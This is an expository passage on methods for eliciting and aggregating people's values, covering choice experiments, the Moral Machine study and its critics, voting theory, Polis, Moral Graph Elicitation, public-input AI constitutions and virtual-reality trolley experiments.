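In this calculation, researchers assume that the third 1,000 hectares is worth as much as the first, and that a footpath adds the same value to a small forest as to a large one. They can relax both assumptions, but they need more data to do so. Many designs keep the number of questions low by assuming in advance that one feature doesn't change the value of another, and researchers can't tell from the answers whether that was right.

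Respondents may also avoid the trade-offs. Someone who finds the pairs tiring may always pick the cheaper forest, and the model's estimate of what this person would pay for trees will then be almost nothing.

The logit rule can give implausible predictions when there are more than two options. If forests A and B have equal values, the rule predicts that each gets half the choices. If a near copy of A is added, it predicts a third for each, although people who preferred B have no reason to switch. This happens because the rule assumes that the random parts are independent, which isn't plausible for two almost identical forests.

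For a council, the most serious risk is that one set of weights may describe nobody. Suppose two plans differ only in whether the region plants the forest. Hikers choose the forest nine times in ten, which corresponds to a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Farmers who would lose grazing land reject it nine times in ten, which corresponds to a weight of about −2.2. If the groups are equally large, half of all choices favour the forest, so a single weight fitted to everyone is zero. The council would conclude that residents don't care about the forest when nearly all of them care a good deal. Fitting separate weights for hikers and farmers would solve this, provided the researchers know which group each person belongs to or have enough choices from each person to work it out.

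*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes methods that reduce a population to one shared set of values. In its alternative, people also indicate how far they would move from their own position, and a computer forms several groups, each with a common position that its members can accept. The region would still have to decide about the forest, but it would at least know that it has two camps.

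### The Moral Machine

The features in a choice experiment don't have to include money. In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

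Each dilemma shows two groups of one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that include a baby, a doctor, a criminal and a dog. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. A session has 13 dilemmas, two on each of six features (sex, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives) and one that is entirely random. The site also randomly varies whether the car has to swerve to save a group, whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These nine features allow about 26 million possible dilemmas, far too many for an ordinary survey, so the researchers wanted a website that would spread on its own.

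Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect for each feature instead of fitting logit weights. This is the probability that visitors spare characters with the feature minus the probability that they spare characters without it, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. Because everything else varies at random, the calculation needs no assumptions about how people combine the features. For age the effect was 0.49. One of the two groups always survives, so visitors spared the young about 75 per cent of the time and the old about 25 per cent.

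An average effect can hide differences between people. An effect of 0.49 could mean that everyone spared the young about three times in four, or that 49 per cent of visitors always spared the young and the rest chose at random.

Visitors' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. The preference for the young conflicts with the rules for automated driving that a German ethics commission issued in 2017, which forbid distinctions by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warn of a backlash if a car kills children it could have spared, but they do not say that governments should follow the public on this.

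They also grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their nine effects. The "Western" cluster contains North America and many European countries. The "Eastern" cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the "Southern" cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places under French influence. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern cluster. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

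These are mostly differences of degree, and the project's public website can exaggerate them by rescaling each preference so that the country with the weakest gets 0 and the country with the strongest gets 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reports that Japan scores 0.00 for sparing the many. This score means only that Japan ranks last on that preference, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the Japanese don't mind how many people die.

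The participants selected themselves, like the people who replied on the region's website about the river. National samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people. Awad and colleagues accept that their data are not "the final word on societal preferences", but they offer some evidence that the data are reliable. The more a country differs from the United States in culture, as measured with the World Values Survey, the more its visitors' choices differ from those of Americans (a correlation of 0.49). Among the 492,921 people who filled in a survey about themselves, no characteristic such as age, sex or income reversed any of the nine preferences.

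This is better evidence for the differences between countries than for the size of the effects. In every country, people who enjoy deciding whom a car should kill may be unusually willing to trade lives. The 0.49 for age would then be too high everywhere, but the correlation with culture could remain.

### Did people want equal treatment?

The Moral Machine doesn't let visitors answer that a self-driving car should ignore age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the lack of such an option made people appear to want unequal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simplified questions. One group had to choose which of two kinds of people a car should save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine results. A second group could also choose equal treatment. In the first group, 87.7 per cent saved women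 over men, while in the second, 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment.

The two figures are compatible. When people must choose one of two answers, someone with a slight preference for saving women gives the same answer as someone who thinks it a moral duty, so the 87.7 per cent figure is weak evidence of how strongly people feel. Bigman and Gray add that if the website had made people choose between Black and white victims, the totals might have shown a racial bias, but that would not justify concluding that the public wants racist cars.

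In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argued in their defence that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing, and that if millions had done so, the effect of age would have vanished. This is true, but ignoring age is hard for someone looking at two pictures that differ mainly in age.

They also objected to the wording. Two of Bigman and Gray's answers began with killing one group, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. That third answer could have been worded as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and kill without considering personal features. Support for equality remained high, at 92.6 per cent for sex and 84.7 per cent for social status. But for half of the questions it was 16 to 27 percentage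 points lower than with the original wording, and 53.1 per cent now wanted to favour people who were obeying the law.

The most useful part of the reply was unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set for each feature after their 13 decisions. The midpoint of each slider meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 people, the midpoint was the most common position for sex, fitness, staying on course, and pedestrians against passengers. For social status, people's choices had favoured high-status characters but their slider settings favoured equality. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices may have exposed a bias that people wouldn't endorse. On age, however, most people still favoured saving the young. Each slider started at a position estimated from the person's earlier choices, which might have influenced where they set it, but the pattern was the same among people who had moved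 that slider.

So the two sides largely agree about sex and status, and a government shouldn't take the forced choices as support for discriminating on either. They still disagree about age. About 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, but the slider data point to unequal treatment. Many people may have no settled view, in which case the method partly determines their answer, as it did with the casino bets.

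Later researchers have reused the choices with different models, each of which has some of the problems described above. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) describes an analysis by Kim and colleagues, who assumed that visitors were trying to maximise utility and worked out how much utility they assigned to each kind of victim. The paper objects that visitors may have been following personal desires or prejudices instead. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits 24 weights to each of 137 countries with a version of the logit rule and treats every country as one voter. A country whose people were evenly split over age would appear indifferent to age in that data.

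*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) screens out bots and keeps only people who gave between 100 and 500 responses. The minimum ensures enough data about each person, but reaching it takes eight sessions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) trained a voting rule on data from 1.3 million people, who made an average of 14 choices each. Such a filter therefore keeps the most enthusiastic players from a group that was already keen enough to play the game.

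### Choosing policies under a shared limit

Governments usually choose from a list of possible measures, only some of which they can afford, rather than between two finished packages. Participatory value evaluation gives citizens the same kind of choice. They see the measures, the expected effects of each and a limit on the total, then choose any combination that fits and explain their choice in writing. They can also recommend doing nothing.

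Mouter and colleagues used the method in the spring of 2020, when the Dutch government was considering how to relax its first COVID-19 lockdown. Participants chose from eight options, such as reopening restaurants or allowing visitors in nursing homes. Their choices were limited by the capacity of the health system instead of money. Each option would increase the pressure on health care by some percentage, and participants could not choose a combination that added more than 50 per cent. They also saw estimates of extra deaths, lasting injuries and households spared a loss of income. The researchers varied these figures, so some people read that an option would cause 200 extra deaths among the over-70s and others read 1,000.

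The researchers ran the consultation with two groups at the same time: 3,358 members of a panel selected to match the population in age and sex, and 26,293 people who came to an open website. Data collection began on 29 April, and policy makers had the results on 6 May. The panel's recommendations would have increased the pressure by 28 per cent on average, and the open group's by 32 per cent. The groups differed more over restaurants, bars and entertainment. In the panel, 20 per cent recommended reopening them and 45 per cent opposed it, whereas the open group had more supporters than opponents. Without the panel, the government could have assumed that the country shared the volunteers' support for reopening.

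The analysis extends the logic of a choice experiment from single options to bundles. The researchers assume that each person picks the bundle with the highest total utility:

U = y₀Ψ₀ + Σ yⱼΨⱼ, subject to y₀ + Σ yⱼcⱼ = B.

Here yⱼ is 1 if the person recommends option j and 0 if not, cⱼ is the pressure that option adds, and B is the limit. Ψⱼ is the option's utility, which depends on its stated effects and on a constant that covers everything else about it. The unused capacity y₀ also has a utility, because people may want hospitals to keep some capacity free.

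One result attracted attention because it weighted deaths differently by age. The estimated weight was −0.8486 per 10,000 deaths under the age of 70 and −0.5084 per 10,000 deaths over 70. Mouter and colleagues concluded that people considered preventing 100 deaths in the younger group as good as preventing 168 in the older one. If the errors in the two weights are independent, the published standard errors give a 95 per cent range of roughly 90 to 250 for the 168. That range includes 100, the value at which deaths in both groups count equally. When the researchers added characteristics such as age, sex and education to the model, the ratio of the two weights gave 148 instead of 168.

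The stated number of deaths also made little difference to what people chose. According to the weights, raising an option's deaths among the over-70s from 200 to 1,000 lowers its utility by only about 4 per cent. The options' constants, which are their utilities before any stated effects are counted, varied far more. The constant for reopening "contact professions", which include osteopaths and tattooists, was more than four times that for lifting all restrictions in the northern provinces. People seem to have judged each measure mainly by what it was, and perhaps didn't know how to take the death tolls into account.

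According to the model, the best combination for the population as a whole was to reopen contact professions and other businesses and to let relatives from different households meet, which would add 32 per cent to the pressure. The best combination included only reopening the contact professions under the most pessimistic figures, and five options under the most optimistic ones. Reopening the contact professions was therefore the safest recommendation, while the other options depended on forecasts that nobody could make with much confidence in April 2020.

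Researchers can learn things from people's written reasons that they can't learn from the numbers alone. In a sample of 600 people, 122 said that relaxing restrictions for the northern provinces would be impossible to enforce because others would travel there, and 113 said that it would undermine solidarity. Better enforcement might win over the first group but probably not the second. The reasons can also keep researchers from overestimating altruism. Of those who recommended allowing contact between relatives, 69 per cent expected no effect on their own lives. Some were being altruistic, but many wrote that they were already breaking the rule.

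Participants study the information alone and can't question an expert or hear a neighbour's objection, a weakness that asking for their reasons doesn't remove. Critics think people form preferences about such unfamiliar matters largely through discussion. A citizens' assembly allows discussion, but the Irish one on abortion took more than a year to make its recommendations, and the Dutch government had only weeks.

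People's choices sometimes conflict with the reasons they give for them. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) studied a consultation in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six energy policies for the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. They give the hypothetical example of someone who supports a solar subsidy that analysts associate with sustainability, but who writes only about saving money. When they gave priority to the written reason in such cases, their estimates of people's values came closer to those of human judges. But 500 participants wrote no reasons, so the points were the only evidence of their values.

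## How do votes turn many people's values into one answer?

Even if the council knew exactly how each resident ranks their values, it would still need a rule for combining the rankings. Several rules seem fair, but they can produce different answers from the same ballots.

### Majorities that form a circle

Suppose a council asks 100 residents to rank liberty, safety and equality. 35 rank them liberty, safety, equality; 33 rank them safety, equality, liberty; and 32 rank them equality, liberty, safety. When the council compares the values in pairs, liberty beats safety by 67 to 33, safety beats equality by 68 to 32, and equality beats liberty by 65 to 35. Each resident's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever value the council puts first, about two thirds of the residents prefer the same alternative.

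This gives power to whoever sets the agenda. Suppose the council votes between two values, then puts the winner against the third. If it starts with liberty and safety, liberty wins and then loses to equality. If it starts with safety and equality, safety wins and then loses to liberty. The value that enters last always wins, so a chair who favours safety can secure it by holding the vote between equality and liberty first.

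The council could replace pairwise votes with another rule, but different rules can pick different winners. If only first choices count, liberty wins with 35 votes, although 65 people prefer equality to it. If the council picks the value that the fewest people rank last, safety wins. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second, liberty wins with 102 points to 101 for safety and 97 for equality.

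### What Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule avoids such problems. He required the rule to turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking of all the options, without cycles. If everyone ranks one option above another, the collective ranking must do the same. The collective order of two options may depend only on how people order those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of voters, only dictatorships meet all these conditions. Under such a rule, whatever one particular person prefers becomes the collective preference, regardless of what everyone else prefers.

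The Borda count fails the independence condition. Suppose six of the 35 people who put liberty first move safety from second place to last. Nobody has changed how they rank liberty against equality, but equality gains six points and beats liberty 103 to 102.

Despite Arrow's theorem, majority votes don't form cycles if all the options fit on a line from left to right and everyone prefers options closer to their own position. The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings alone and so ignore how strongly people feel. The economist Amartya Sen, whom Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) quote in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, concluded that collective choices need more information than rankings provide.

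Arrow assumed that voters report their rankings honestly. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately studied what happens when voters can misreport. They considered rules that pick one winner without using chance, where at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking. Under any such rule except a dictatorship, a voter can sometimes get a better result by lying about their preferences.

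For example, if only first choices are counted and everyone votes honestly, liberty wins with 35 votes, which is the worst result for the 33 people who put safety first. If four of them vote for equality instead, equality wins by 36 to 35. The theorem concerns a single voter, like the fourth of these people once the other three have switched. That person needs to know a good deal about how others will vote, and the theorem doesn't show how often a voter can gain by voting dishonestly. Strategic votes also make the council's records misleading, because the four ballots suggest that these people value equality most.

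Voters have no reason to lie in a majority vote between two options. The same is true for some questions about amounts. Say five households want the council to spend 10, 20, 30, 60 and 100 on the river, and each is less happy the further the result is from its own figure. The average is 44, but the last household can raise it to 124 by claiming to want 500. If the council uses the median, which is 30, that claim doesn't change the result. Using the median works when the options fall along a single scale, which liberty, safety and equality don't.

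### Ballots that record more than a ranking

In approval voting, people mark every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. Unlike a ranking, the ballot shows which options each person finds acceptable and which they don't, but it doesn't show how they would order the options within each group.

Suppose the 33 residents who put safety first approve both safety and equality, while everyone else approves only their first choice. Equality wins with 65 marks. If the 35 people who put liberty first also approve safety, safety wins with 68, even though nobody's ranking has changed. Supporters see this as a strength, because the result depends on how many people find each option acceptable. Critics object that "acceptable" has no fixed meaning. The people who put liberty first also have a reason to approve safety even if they find it unacceptable, because doing so stops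 equality from winning. Gibbard's proof covers ballots of any kind, so approval voting can't rule out strategic voting either.

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl helped develop, is designed to record how strongly voters feel. Each person gets the same number of credits to spend across several decisions, and casting v votes on one decision takes v² credits. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and ten take 100.

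The cost in credits is the square of the number of votes so that people who care roughly twice as much cast about twice as many votes. The last of v votes costs 2v − 1 credits, so each extra vote costs more than the one before. If people buy votes until the next one costs more than it is worth to them, someone who values a vote at 9 credits buys five, because the fifth costs 9, and someone who values a vote at 19 credits buys ten. At a flat price per vote, anyone who valued a vote at more than the price would keep buying until their credits ran out.

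In the earlier example of a town, 60 of 100 residents slightly prefer lower hospital charges and 40 care intensely about the river. If the 60 spend 4 credits each, they cast 120 votes. If the 40 spend 25 credits each, they cast 200, and the river wins.

However, credits measure how much someone cares about one question compared with the others on the ballot. A resident who cares mildly about the river and not at all about anything else will spend everything on it. The council could also weaken the river's supporters by adding a question about a school that those supporters want to save. Giving everyone equal credits assumes that each person's concerns add up to the same total, which is an extra assumption about how to compare people. Letting residents pay with money instead would give the rich more votes. Voters can also collude. One person needs 100 credits to cast ten votes, but ten people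 who cast one vote each need only 10 in total, so anyone who can recruit friends or create false accounts can gain influence with fewer credits.

### Letting models of the voters vote

All these rules require people to vote on each question, but there is no time for a vote when a self-driving car's brakes fail. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues propose using statistical models of the voters to decide new cases. They built such a system from visitors' choices on the Moral Machine website.

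First, each voter compares pairs of outcomes. Second, a computer works out how much weight the voter gives to each of 23 features, such as the number of female doctors or whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. As in a choice experiment, the weighted features add up to a score for each outcome, and the gap between two scores determines the probability that the voter prefers one outcome to the other. Third, the computer averages all the voters' weights in advance, because a car can't run 1.3 million models in the split second it has to act. Fourth, the car uses the average weights to score the outcomes it faces and picks the one with the highest score.

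Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under the averaged model, the Borda count and most other common rules would accept the same outcome as a winner, so nobody has to choose between rules. The averaged model gives each outcome a single score, and single scores can't form a cycle. If the voters disagreed as the 100 residents do, the averaging would remove the cycle before any vote took place.

They also tested how much averaging changes the result. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model gave the same outcome as a Borda count across the separate voter models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options, and 95.1 per cent with ten. The test compares models only with other models, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen. The separate models are probably rough, because the real visitors made only about 14 comparisons each. In a simulation with invented voters, even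 models based on 30 comparisons per voter led to the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time.

More questions would help. Some of the same researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food, and modelled a few dozen of its staff, volunteers, donors and recipients. Many of them answered up to 100 questions, and the models correctly predicted about 90 per cent of their choices. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) calls this general approach "virtual democracy" and notes that such systems only choose among fixed options. A model of Ruth could vote for the river over the hospital, but it couldn't suggest a cheaper way to do both.

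Averaging also gives minorities less than their share. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences. In their analysis, the minority wins a smaller share of the disputed cases when the groups disagree more often. Their formulas imply that a minority of 30 per cent wins about 26 per cent of the disputed cases if it agrees with the majority on half of all possible cases, and about 13 per cent if it agrees on only one case in six.

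This happens even if everyone is honest. If the groups know how the system works, the majority can exaggerate its weights until the average matches its true preferences exactly, whatever the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the groups settle on fixed reports that neither could improve on. An ordinary majority vote on each case would give the same result, so averaging is no worse than voting here, but it doesn't produce the compromise that people might expect from an average. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, since they were taking part in a study of moral judgements, but they might have one if carmakers used the answers.

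One alternative is to pick a voter at random and let that person's model decide. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30 per cent minority wins 30 per cent of disputes on average. But one person with unusual views could decide who dies, and Gibbard considered such methods unattractive. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) instead uses voting rules designed to give minorities a fair share over a long series of decisions. Because each person gave so few answers, its voters are models of whole countries. This may protect a country that disagrees with the rest of the world, but not a minority within a country, whose answers go into the same national model.

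### Mapping opinions with Polis

Polis, an online platform, lets participants write the options themselves as short statements, such as "The footpath must stay open". Others can vote to agree, disagree or pass, but they can't reply. The software then groups people who voted alike and looks for statements that have support in every group.

A voting system can favour statements that different groups support by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement. Suppose one group has 700 people and another has 300. If 90 per cent of the larger group and 20 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, its score is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement that 60 per cent of each group agrees with scores 0.36. The first statement has more supporters overall, 690 to 600, but the second ranks higher because most people in both groups agree with it.

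However, vague statements easily win support from everyone. Klingefjord and colleagues give examples from a Polis exercise about how a chatbot should behave, including "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". They ask whether people who agree with such a statement share a value. Two people with opposite views on abortion could agree that a chatbot should do the right thing when asked for advice on the subject.

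### Moral Graph Elicitation

Klingefjord and colleagues designed Moral Graph Elicitation to get more specific answers. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 asks a participant how ChatGPT should respond to a difficult question. Whatever she replies, it asks what she pays attention to when making similar choices in her own life. The chatbot tries to leave out anything that matters only as a means. For example, if she is choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, she needs it to be open, but its intimacy reflects something she cares about for its own sake.

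The chatbot puts the result on a "values card", which has a title and a list of things to pay attention to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists signs of genuine curiosity and opportunities to guide someone towards their passions. The participant can ask for changes until the card seems right. The system merges cards that express the same value.

Next, participants compare values. GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who used to act on one value and now acts on another, and participants say whether this person has become wiser. Here, "wiser" means that the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that context. For instance, participants thought that a parent who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser.

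If most voters agree, the computer draws an arrow from the old value to the new one and labels it with the context, such as advising someone in distress. These arrows make up the "moral graph". The researchers find the leading values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that other values point to, so a vote for A over B also helps D if people consider D wiser than A.

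In the trial, 500 people, selected to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, each discussed one of three questions: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters used at the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The process typically took 15 minutes. The trial produced a graph of 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented. When the researchers showed people where their own value was in the graph, 89 per cent thought its position was fair.

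The 89.1 per cent doesn't show that participants agreed about abortion. It also doesn't show that they would like a chatbot trained on the graph, because nobody had trained one. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial, predicts that satisfaction will fall once the graph has consequences that some people dislike. Participants may also have been rating a pleasant conversation about themselves, in which they could correct the summary. When the researchers compared their process with two Polis exercises of 300 people each, theirs scored higher on every question they considered relevant, but Polis participants don't get a personal interview.

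A published interview shows how a participant's view can be recorded incorrectly. A woman told the chatbot that the Christian girl should not have an abortion. The chatbot produced a card stating that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted this for Christians but refused to encourage anyone to follow what she considered a false religion. When the chatbot asked again, she replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." It thanked her for submitting her value, but the printed card doesn't include that condition. A system that used this card to advise a Muslim would do what she had rejected.

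The votes about wisdom have a similar weakness. Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so agreement may partly reflect how persuasive the stories were. The researchers accept that the model could bias the results. A good test would be to show other participants a story in which the same change is reversed.

One trial gives some encouraging evidence that the method brings out expertise, though only for one value. Women who had considered an abortion expressed "Informed Autonomy" more often than any other value. As more people took part, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

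The researchers also suggest that their extra information could help overcome the impasses of social choice theory, but they don't develop the idea. The graph avoids Arrow's conditions in one respect, because it doesn't have to rank every pair of values, but it doesn't resolve cycles. The trial produced one small cycle, and they ignored its arrows. They expect more cycles on questions where one side can gain only if the other loses, and suggest voting or separate models for such cases.

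### What AI developers did with the answers

The Polis statements about doing the right thing and being fun came from a 2023 exercise by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge possible answers. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), the two organisations recruited a demographically representative group of 1,000 people to draft a public version, then trained a model on it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes its performance as equivalent or superior.

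Anthropic kept its own constitution rather than adopting the public one, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI funded several experiments in collective decision-making, including Moral Graph Elicitation, through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. It later surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Positive Alignment* reports that OpenAI changed parts of the document where public opinion differed from its policies. But it rejected some proposals, including ones to allow erotica and custom political content, because of their risks.

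*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that developers have explored such efforts but not "meaningfully adopted" them. That seems a little harsh on OpenAI, which did change its rules. But in both cases the company decided which answers to act on, so participants were giving advice, much as Ruth does when she fills in the council's form. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public keep revising the constitution, which would at least let people respond to what a developer had done with their earlier answers.

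### Several agreements instead of one

A single constitution also applies to people who disagreed with it. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues instead proposed a separate agreement for each of several groups, and tested this on data from 876 participants in the 2020 energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. Each person's data consist of weights for five values, such as cost-effectiveness and self-determination, and a table showing which values are relevant to each of six policies.

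The computer links people whose positions are close enough, adding and breaking links as positions change. In each round, everyone moves a little towards the people they are linked to, while a pull towards their original position holds them back, most strongly on the values they care about most. In the end, the people in each connected group share one position.

The grouping depends on how much difference is tolerated within a group. In principle, each person states their own tolerance, but the consultation hadn't asked for it, so the researchers derived a common one from the distances between participants. With the tightest setting they found 45 groups, many with only one member. Looser settings gave eight groups, then three, then one. They prefer the result with eight groups, which rank the policies very differently. One group's first choice is for the municipality to become the sustainable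 energy provider for the whole country, and another group ranks it last.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that people were much better off under several agreements than under one. But they measure this by how close an agreement is to a person's original values, so smaller groups will nearly always score better, and giving each of the 876 people their own agreement would score best. The data can't show whether people would accept the agreements.

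The groups could still be useful if people with similar values live near each other and the municipality can adopt different policies in different districts, as the researchers suggest. If it needs one policy for everyone, it has to combine the eight rankings. Giving each group one vote would let a handful of people count as much as several hundred, while weighting groups by size would again let the largest ones decide. The combined rankings could also form a cycle.

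## What do people show when they act inside a simulation?

In surveys, choice experiments and ballots, people respond to a description of a situation. Some researchers prefer to put participants in a simulation of the situation and record what they do. They hope to observe behavior closer to real conduct, because participants see the people affected and have limited time to act.

Researchers can learn different things depending on what a participant can change in the simulation. In a virtual-reality dilemma, she decides whether to take a single action. In a game, she makes a series of choices, and earlier choices can affect later ones. In some economic experiments, she can vote on the rules of a small simulated economy. In some machine-learning research, she only watches a simulated agent and rates or corrects what it does.

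### Pushing a man off a footbridge

In the "footbridge" dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can save them only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people who read about this say they wouldn't push him. Most do approve of diverting the trolley in the "switch" dilemma, where it kills one worker on a side track. Psychologists call killing one person to save five the "utilitarian" response. When they simulate these dilemmas, they record whether the participant acts, and often her heart rate or how much she sweats. They take a push as a sign that she gives most weight to the number of lives, and inaction as a sign that she objects to the killing.

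Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, tested 40 psychology students in Plymouth, 35 of them women. Half read the footbridge dilemma along with nine other dilemmas. They had ten seconds to answer whether pushing the large man was morally acceptable, and another ten to answer whether they would do it. The other half wore a headset that placed them on the bridge behind him. After half a minute, a voice told them that a train was coming. The speaker then said he or she was too far away to help, but that they could save the people in the train's path by pushing the man onto the tracks. They had ten seconds to push with a joystick or do nothing, and then watched the collision.

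Four of the 20 readers (20 per cent) judged pushing acceptable, and two (10 per cent) said they would do it. Fourteen of the 20 people in virtual reality (70 per cent) pushed. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 60 members of the public, 10 per cent of the readers judged pushing acceptable and 10 per cent said they would do it, while 63.3 per cent of those on the virtual bridge pushed.

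Groups of 20 give only a rough estimate of each share. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 48 to 85 per cent for the 70 per cent share and about 3 to 30 per cent for the 10 per cent share. But the intervals don't overlap, and the second experiment found a similar gap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Each person either read the dilemma or faced it, so neither experiment could show whether anyone did what they had condemned. In the second one, the people on the bridge also scored higher than the readers on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, although the researchers had assigned people at random. *Alcohol, empathy, and morality* avoids this problem by having each of its 48 participants both judge the written dilemma and face the virtual one. According to *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of 29 papers (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), 75 per cent of the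 group that drank a placebo pushed the man, but only 25 per cent approved of pushing him in the written dilemma. So at least half of that group pushed him without approving of it on paper.

The voice is harder to rule out as an explanation. The written version mentioned both the stranger's death and the five workers' survival, whereas the voice spoke of saving people and suggested the push. Francis and colleagues accept that this might have drawn attention to saving the workers, but reply that anyone standing on the bridge can see that the push will kill the man. They did rule out some other explanations. Students who answered written dilemmas with a joystick gave much the same answers as those who used a keyboard, and most people who pushed in the simulation did so before the workers began to shout for help. However, everyone who faced the virtual bridge in these experiments heard the voice.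 *Alcohol, empathy, and morality* took its virtual task from Francis and colleagues, so its results can't show whether the voice made a difference.

Other experiments found smaller gaps. In the first experiment of *Simulating Moral Actions*, participants couldn't see the victims and pushed using a robotic device that simulated physical force. In *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality*, Terbeck, Charlesford and colleagues (2021) interviewed 107 people after the dilemma, 60 of whom had faced it in virtual reality. The gap they found was not statistically significant, and participants had chosen whether to do the virtual-reality session or the questionnaire.

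| Footbridge experiment | Approved of pushing on paper | Pushed in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Francis and colleagues, students | 20% | 70% |
| Francis and colleagues, public | 10% | 63% |
| *Simulating Moral Actions*, first experiment | 41% | 54% |
| *Alcohol, empathy, and morality*, placebo | 25% | 75% |
| *Alcohol, empathy, and morality*, two alcohol groups | 6% | 69% |
| Terbeck and colleagues | 30% | 43% |

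The gap runs in the same direction every time, but its size varies from 13 to 63 percentage points, so a researcher who wanted to correct written answers for it wouldn't know how much to add.

The reason for the gap is also uncertain. Francis and colleagues tentatively favour an explanation based on psychologist Fiery Cushman's distinction between the value people attach to an act and the value they attach to its outcome. In this account, a reader thinks mainly about the act of pushing, while someone on the bridge can see the five people who are about to die. But Pucci and Gagliardi describe a later experiment in which making the consequences of doing nothing easier to see and hear had no significant effect on how many people pushed.

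### Diverting the train

Navarrete, McDonald and colleagues (2012), in *Virtual morality*, simulated the switch dilemma with 293 people. When saving the five people required pulling a lever, 90.5 per cent pulled it. When saving them required leaving the lever alone, 88.5 per cent did so. These shares matched answers in earlier surveys, so the researchers concluded that judgement and action agree in such cases.

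Patil, Cogoni and colleagues (2014), in *Affective basis of judgment-behavior discrepancy in virtual experiences of moral dilemmas*, objected that this compared one group's acts with another group's answers. They gave the same people four dilemmas of the switch type, once as text and once as a simulation on an ordinary screen, an average of 102 days apart. They recruited 40 people and analysed data from 34. On average, people chose the utilitarian option in 76 per cent of the written dilemmas and 95 per cent of the simulated ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected the simulation to arouse more emotion and emotion to make people less willing to sacrifice anyone.

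The order of the sessions affected the results. Of the 19 people who read the text first, 11 became more utilitarian in the simulation and none became less so. Of the 15 who started with the simulation, only four were more utilitarian there than on paper, one was less so, and the difference was no longer significant. Perhaps sacrificing one person on screen made people more inclined to approve of it in writing. Because the gap depended on the order, it is hard to treat it as a fixed difference between what people say and what they do.

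In both studies, around nine people in ten or more saved the larger group in the simulation. The studies differ mainly in how many people gave the utilitarian answer in writing. In the surveys that Navarrete and colleagues used, that figure was already near 90 per cent, so a simulation could hardly raise it.

### What the act is evidence of

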